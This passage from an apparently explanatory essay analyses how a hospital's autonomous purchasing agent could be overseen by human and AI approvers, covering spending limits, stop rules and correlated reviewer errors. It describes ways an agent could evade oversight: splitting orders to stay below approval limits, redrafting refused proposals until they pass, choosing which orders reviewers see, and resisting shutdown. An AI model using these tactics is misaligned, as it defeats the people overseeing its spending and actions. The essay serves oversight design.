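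The agent may also decide what counts as one order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a person review purchases above a set value, and accepts that this makes the system slower and harder to expand. If the hospital set the limit at $10,000, the agent could place twelve $9,000 orders and spend $108,000 without anyone's approval. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns of the same problem with financial agents whose individual actions all stay below a ceiling. A second limit, on total spending, would close this gap.

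Some combinations of orders are harder to detect than a total. One order might give a supplier access to the hospital's network, and another might connect that network to patient records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an approver who reviews each action separately cannot see such a combination, and that someone with a full log can see it only if they are willing to piece it together. The paper proposes a ledger that shows the approver what the next action would complete, given what the agent has already done.

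### What each approver can catch

Another reason to want three approvers, besides disagreement, is that they may notice different mistakes. Suppose that of every 100 bad orders, 40 are overpriced, 40 are for the wrong product and 20 are from fraudulent suppliers. Each approver catches 80 percent of the mistakes in their own field and none of the others.

| Approvers | Bad orders caught out of 100 |
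|---|---|
| Finance officer | 32 |
| Two finance officers | 38 at most |
| Finance officer and nurse | 64 |
| Finance officer, nurse and security officer | 80 |

A second finance officer adds at most 6 to the total, and nothing if both officers rely on the same out-of-date price list, whereas the nurse adds 32. An approver with the same aims and information as another is therefore a poor choice, although the hospital may find a second finance officer easier to recruit than a nurse with time to spare.

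The figures are based on the assumption that no approver checks less carefully because others are also checking. In Westbrook's nursing trial, early-career nurses caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check after them. Separate fields of expertise might reduce this problem, since a finance officer is unlikely to expect the nurse to check the price.

### Ten steps and 200 orders

Now suppose the agent is replacing the hospital's infusion pumps. The plan has ten steps, including choosing a supplier, signing a contract and arranging training, and all three approvers must agree at each step. If each approver independently approves each step with probability 0.95, the chance that they approve the whole plan is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. With one approver it would be 0.60. If all three instead voted once on the entire plan, each with the same probability of approval, it would be 0.86,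 but they could not veto a step that turned out badly.

Unlike a parliament, an agent can redraft a refused proposal in seconds. If each approver reconsiders a refused step once, with the same 0.95 chance of passing it, the plan's chance of success rises from 0.21 to about 0.93. As in Oakland, retrying works only when refusals are accidents or the agent can fix their cause.

Redrafting also makes bad orders more likely to be approved, just as repeated requests help a coding agent's dangerous commands get through. The hospital could limit the number of attempts or show approvers what their colleagues had already refused. Showing them earlier refusals would make their judgements less independent, but here that would probably help.

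Time is a more immediate obstacle. At 200 orders a day and three minutes per review, each of the three approvers would spend ten hours a day reviewing orders, which is longer than a normal shift. If they could spare only two hours each, they would have 36 seconds per order.

The evidence from coding agents suggests that overloaded approvers would react differently depending on who suffers from a delay. A nurse whose ward is waiting for supplies would have a reason to approve orders quickly, while a security officer whose work didn't depend on them could leave them in the queue. If so, the hospital's orders would be held up by the slowest approver, and the most hurried one still wouldn't check them carefully.

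If only the 20 riskiest orders went to all three approvers, reviewing them would take three hours of the approvers' combined time. Someone would have to choose those orders, and an agent that sorted its own orders would control which ones the approvers saw. Fixed rules, such as sending every new supplier and every controlled drug for review, would avoid this but miss risks nobody had thought of.

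### Starting and stopping

A rule that requires consent protects the status quo. Before the agent places an order, the status quo is that nothing happens. Once the agent is running, the status quo is that it keeps running, so requiring everyone's consent to stop it protects the agent's activity.

Suppose the agent starts paying a fraudulent supplier. Each of the three approvers has a 90 percent chance of backing a justified stop, independently of the others. On any working day, each also has a 2 percent chance of wanting to stop the agent for no good reason. The table shows the results over a year of 250 working days.

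| Who must agree to stop the agent | Chance of a justified stop | Needless stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | almost none |
| Any two | 97% | 0.3 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 15 |

Requiring all three to agree to stop the agent would let the fraud continue more than a quarter of the time. Letting any one of them stop it almost guarantees a justified stop, but also gives the hospital about 15 needless stops a year. If the agent needs stopping once a year, requiring one approver instead of two is worthwhile only if a failure to stop it would do more than about 530 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could easily be true of an autonomous weapon. For a purchasing agent, it depends on how much money the agent can spend before someone else notices.

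*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires several qualified people to approve actions above a certain level of risk, but lets an authorised operator halt the system at any time. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI model does not behave as intended. If stopping an agent required its cooperation, the agent could in effect veto its own shutdown.

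The hospital also needs a rule for restarting the agent. If all three must agree, one objector can keep it switched off for weeks and ask for a favour in return for consent. A compromise would let anyone stop the agent for a day but require a second person to extend the stop. The agent could still be stopped quickly, and most needless stops would be short.

Even a short stop can do harm. If the agent has cancelled an old supply contract and someone stops it before it signs the new one, the hospital may run out of a medicine. People can stop an agent safely only if they know what it has left unfinished and can finish or undo it themselves.

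A cooling-off period is a middle option between requiring prior approval and relying on an emergency stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests delaying transactions before they clear so that people have time to intervene. If an order goes through after 24 hours unless someone objects, a busy approver no longer holds it up. But if each of the three approvers independently has an even chance of looking at an order in time, one order in eight will go through without any of them seeing it. If approval were required first, those orders would wait. The hospital might accept this risk for bandages it could return, but not for a payment it could never recover.

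### How colleagues differ from political parties

The hospital's approvers are colleagues who presumably all want patients to get the right supplies at a fair price, whereas governing parties compete for votes. The approvers will often disagree because they have different information, and a conversation may settle the matter. If the nurse explains why a cheaper catheter doesn't fit the hospital's equipment, the finance officer may change their mind. The evidence on juries and nurses is therefore probably a better guide than the evidence on coalition governments.

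Shared goals may not last if managers judge each department separately. A finance officer who has to meet a budget target may refuse an order that would save the nurses time, even if the hospital as a whole would gain.

Employees usually have a manager who can overrule them. If the hospital's director can place an order over the finance officer's objection, the finance officer is an approval point but not a veto player. The director's power to overrule prevents deadlock, but it leaves the three signatures offering little protection against the director. An employee may also sign because refusing would endanger their job. Sahoo and colleagues therefore want people who use a veto to be protected from retaliation.

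### AI systems as approvers

A hospital could avoid spending 30 hours a day on reviews by letting AI systems do some of them. It could then have many more approvers, but it would gain less from each one if they tended to make the same mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine AI models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

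If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In the main test *r* was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, three such models would be equivalent to about 1.7, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. A hospital that required nine AI approvals might therefore be far too confident in an order that received them all.

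Judging sentences is different from approving purchases. Kohli also deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people did not choose. The models are also older than today's. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be just as closely correlated.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in a separate test with different models, where ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing models from different families or changing the style of their instructions did not remove the shared errors. A hospital that bought its AI approvers from three companies therefore could not assume that their errors would be independent.

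Approvers can also make the same mistake because they work from the same poor instructions or data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pilot with two AI verifiers built on models from different companies. Their instructions counted any change in a document's version number as a failure, and the researchers had to reword the instructions before the main test. In a hospital, a similar fault could block every order whose price list had been updated.

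Letting AI reviewers talk to each other may make matters worse. *Adversarial Review* (2026) calls it "false consensus" when two agents reviewing software agree without enough evidence, perhaps only because the conversation pushes them to converge. It recommends that a reviewer answer each criticism with evidence from the code. The hospital could similarly require its AI approvers to cite the contract or the price list, and to record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

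Two experiments from November 2026 are closer to the hospital's situation because they concern actions and proposals. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) recorded every database change that agents made while handling 2,160 simulated airline and retail tasks. Adding gates, safeguards that intervene before a change, did not significantly reduce the number of changes the agents made too early.

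The researchers then compared AI judges with human reviewers on 120 of the tasks. The AI judges passed nearly all the forbidden changes. When one of them also received the policy document, it caught all 11 forbidden cases but failed most of the tasks the agents had completed correctly. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show why an approver shouldn't be judged only by how many bad actions it stops, since one that refused everything would also have caught all 11.

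*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examined AI reviewers that could overrule a proposal. Each of two models reviewed 96 correct proposals and 96 that broke a rule. Limiting their power to overrule stopped one model from spoiling eight good outcomes but also prevented two repairs. It stopped the other from spoiling five and prevented no repairs. The overall gain was only about 3 percentage points for each model, and for the first it could have been zero. Still, the experiment shows a danger that a simple veto avoids. A reviewer that can rewrite a good order, rather than only block it, may send the hospital the wrong medicine.

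### What nobody seems to have tested

The tests of AI reviewers support the prediction that approvers who share errors add little. They don't show how three people would behave. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that either one person or a team can oversee an AI system, but this doesn't settle which works better. Wang and colleagues surveyed the ways agents ask for permission and compared them on six features, such as what the person approves and how much information they see, but the number of approvers was not one of them.

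We therefore do not know whether distance between approvers matters more than their number when the proposals come from an AI agent. Nor has anyone directly tested whether agents learn to draft or time their proposals to suit the most reluctant approver, or how often people would needlessly stop an agent if each of them could do so alone. The hospital figures follow from the assumptions, and real approvers could depart from all of them.

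A hospital could test part of this by planting bad orders among real ones and blocking any planted order before it reached a supplier. Suppose one approver misses 20 percent of the planted orders and three approvers together miss 10 percent. The hospital would need about 200 planted orders under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At four each working day, that would take ten weeks for one approver and another ten for three. The hospital would also need to include some unusual but legitimate orders to measure how many good orders the extra approvers refused.
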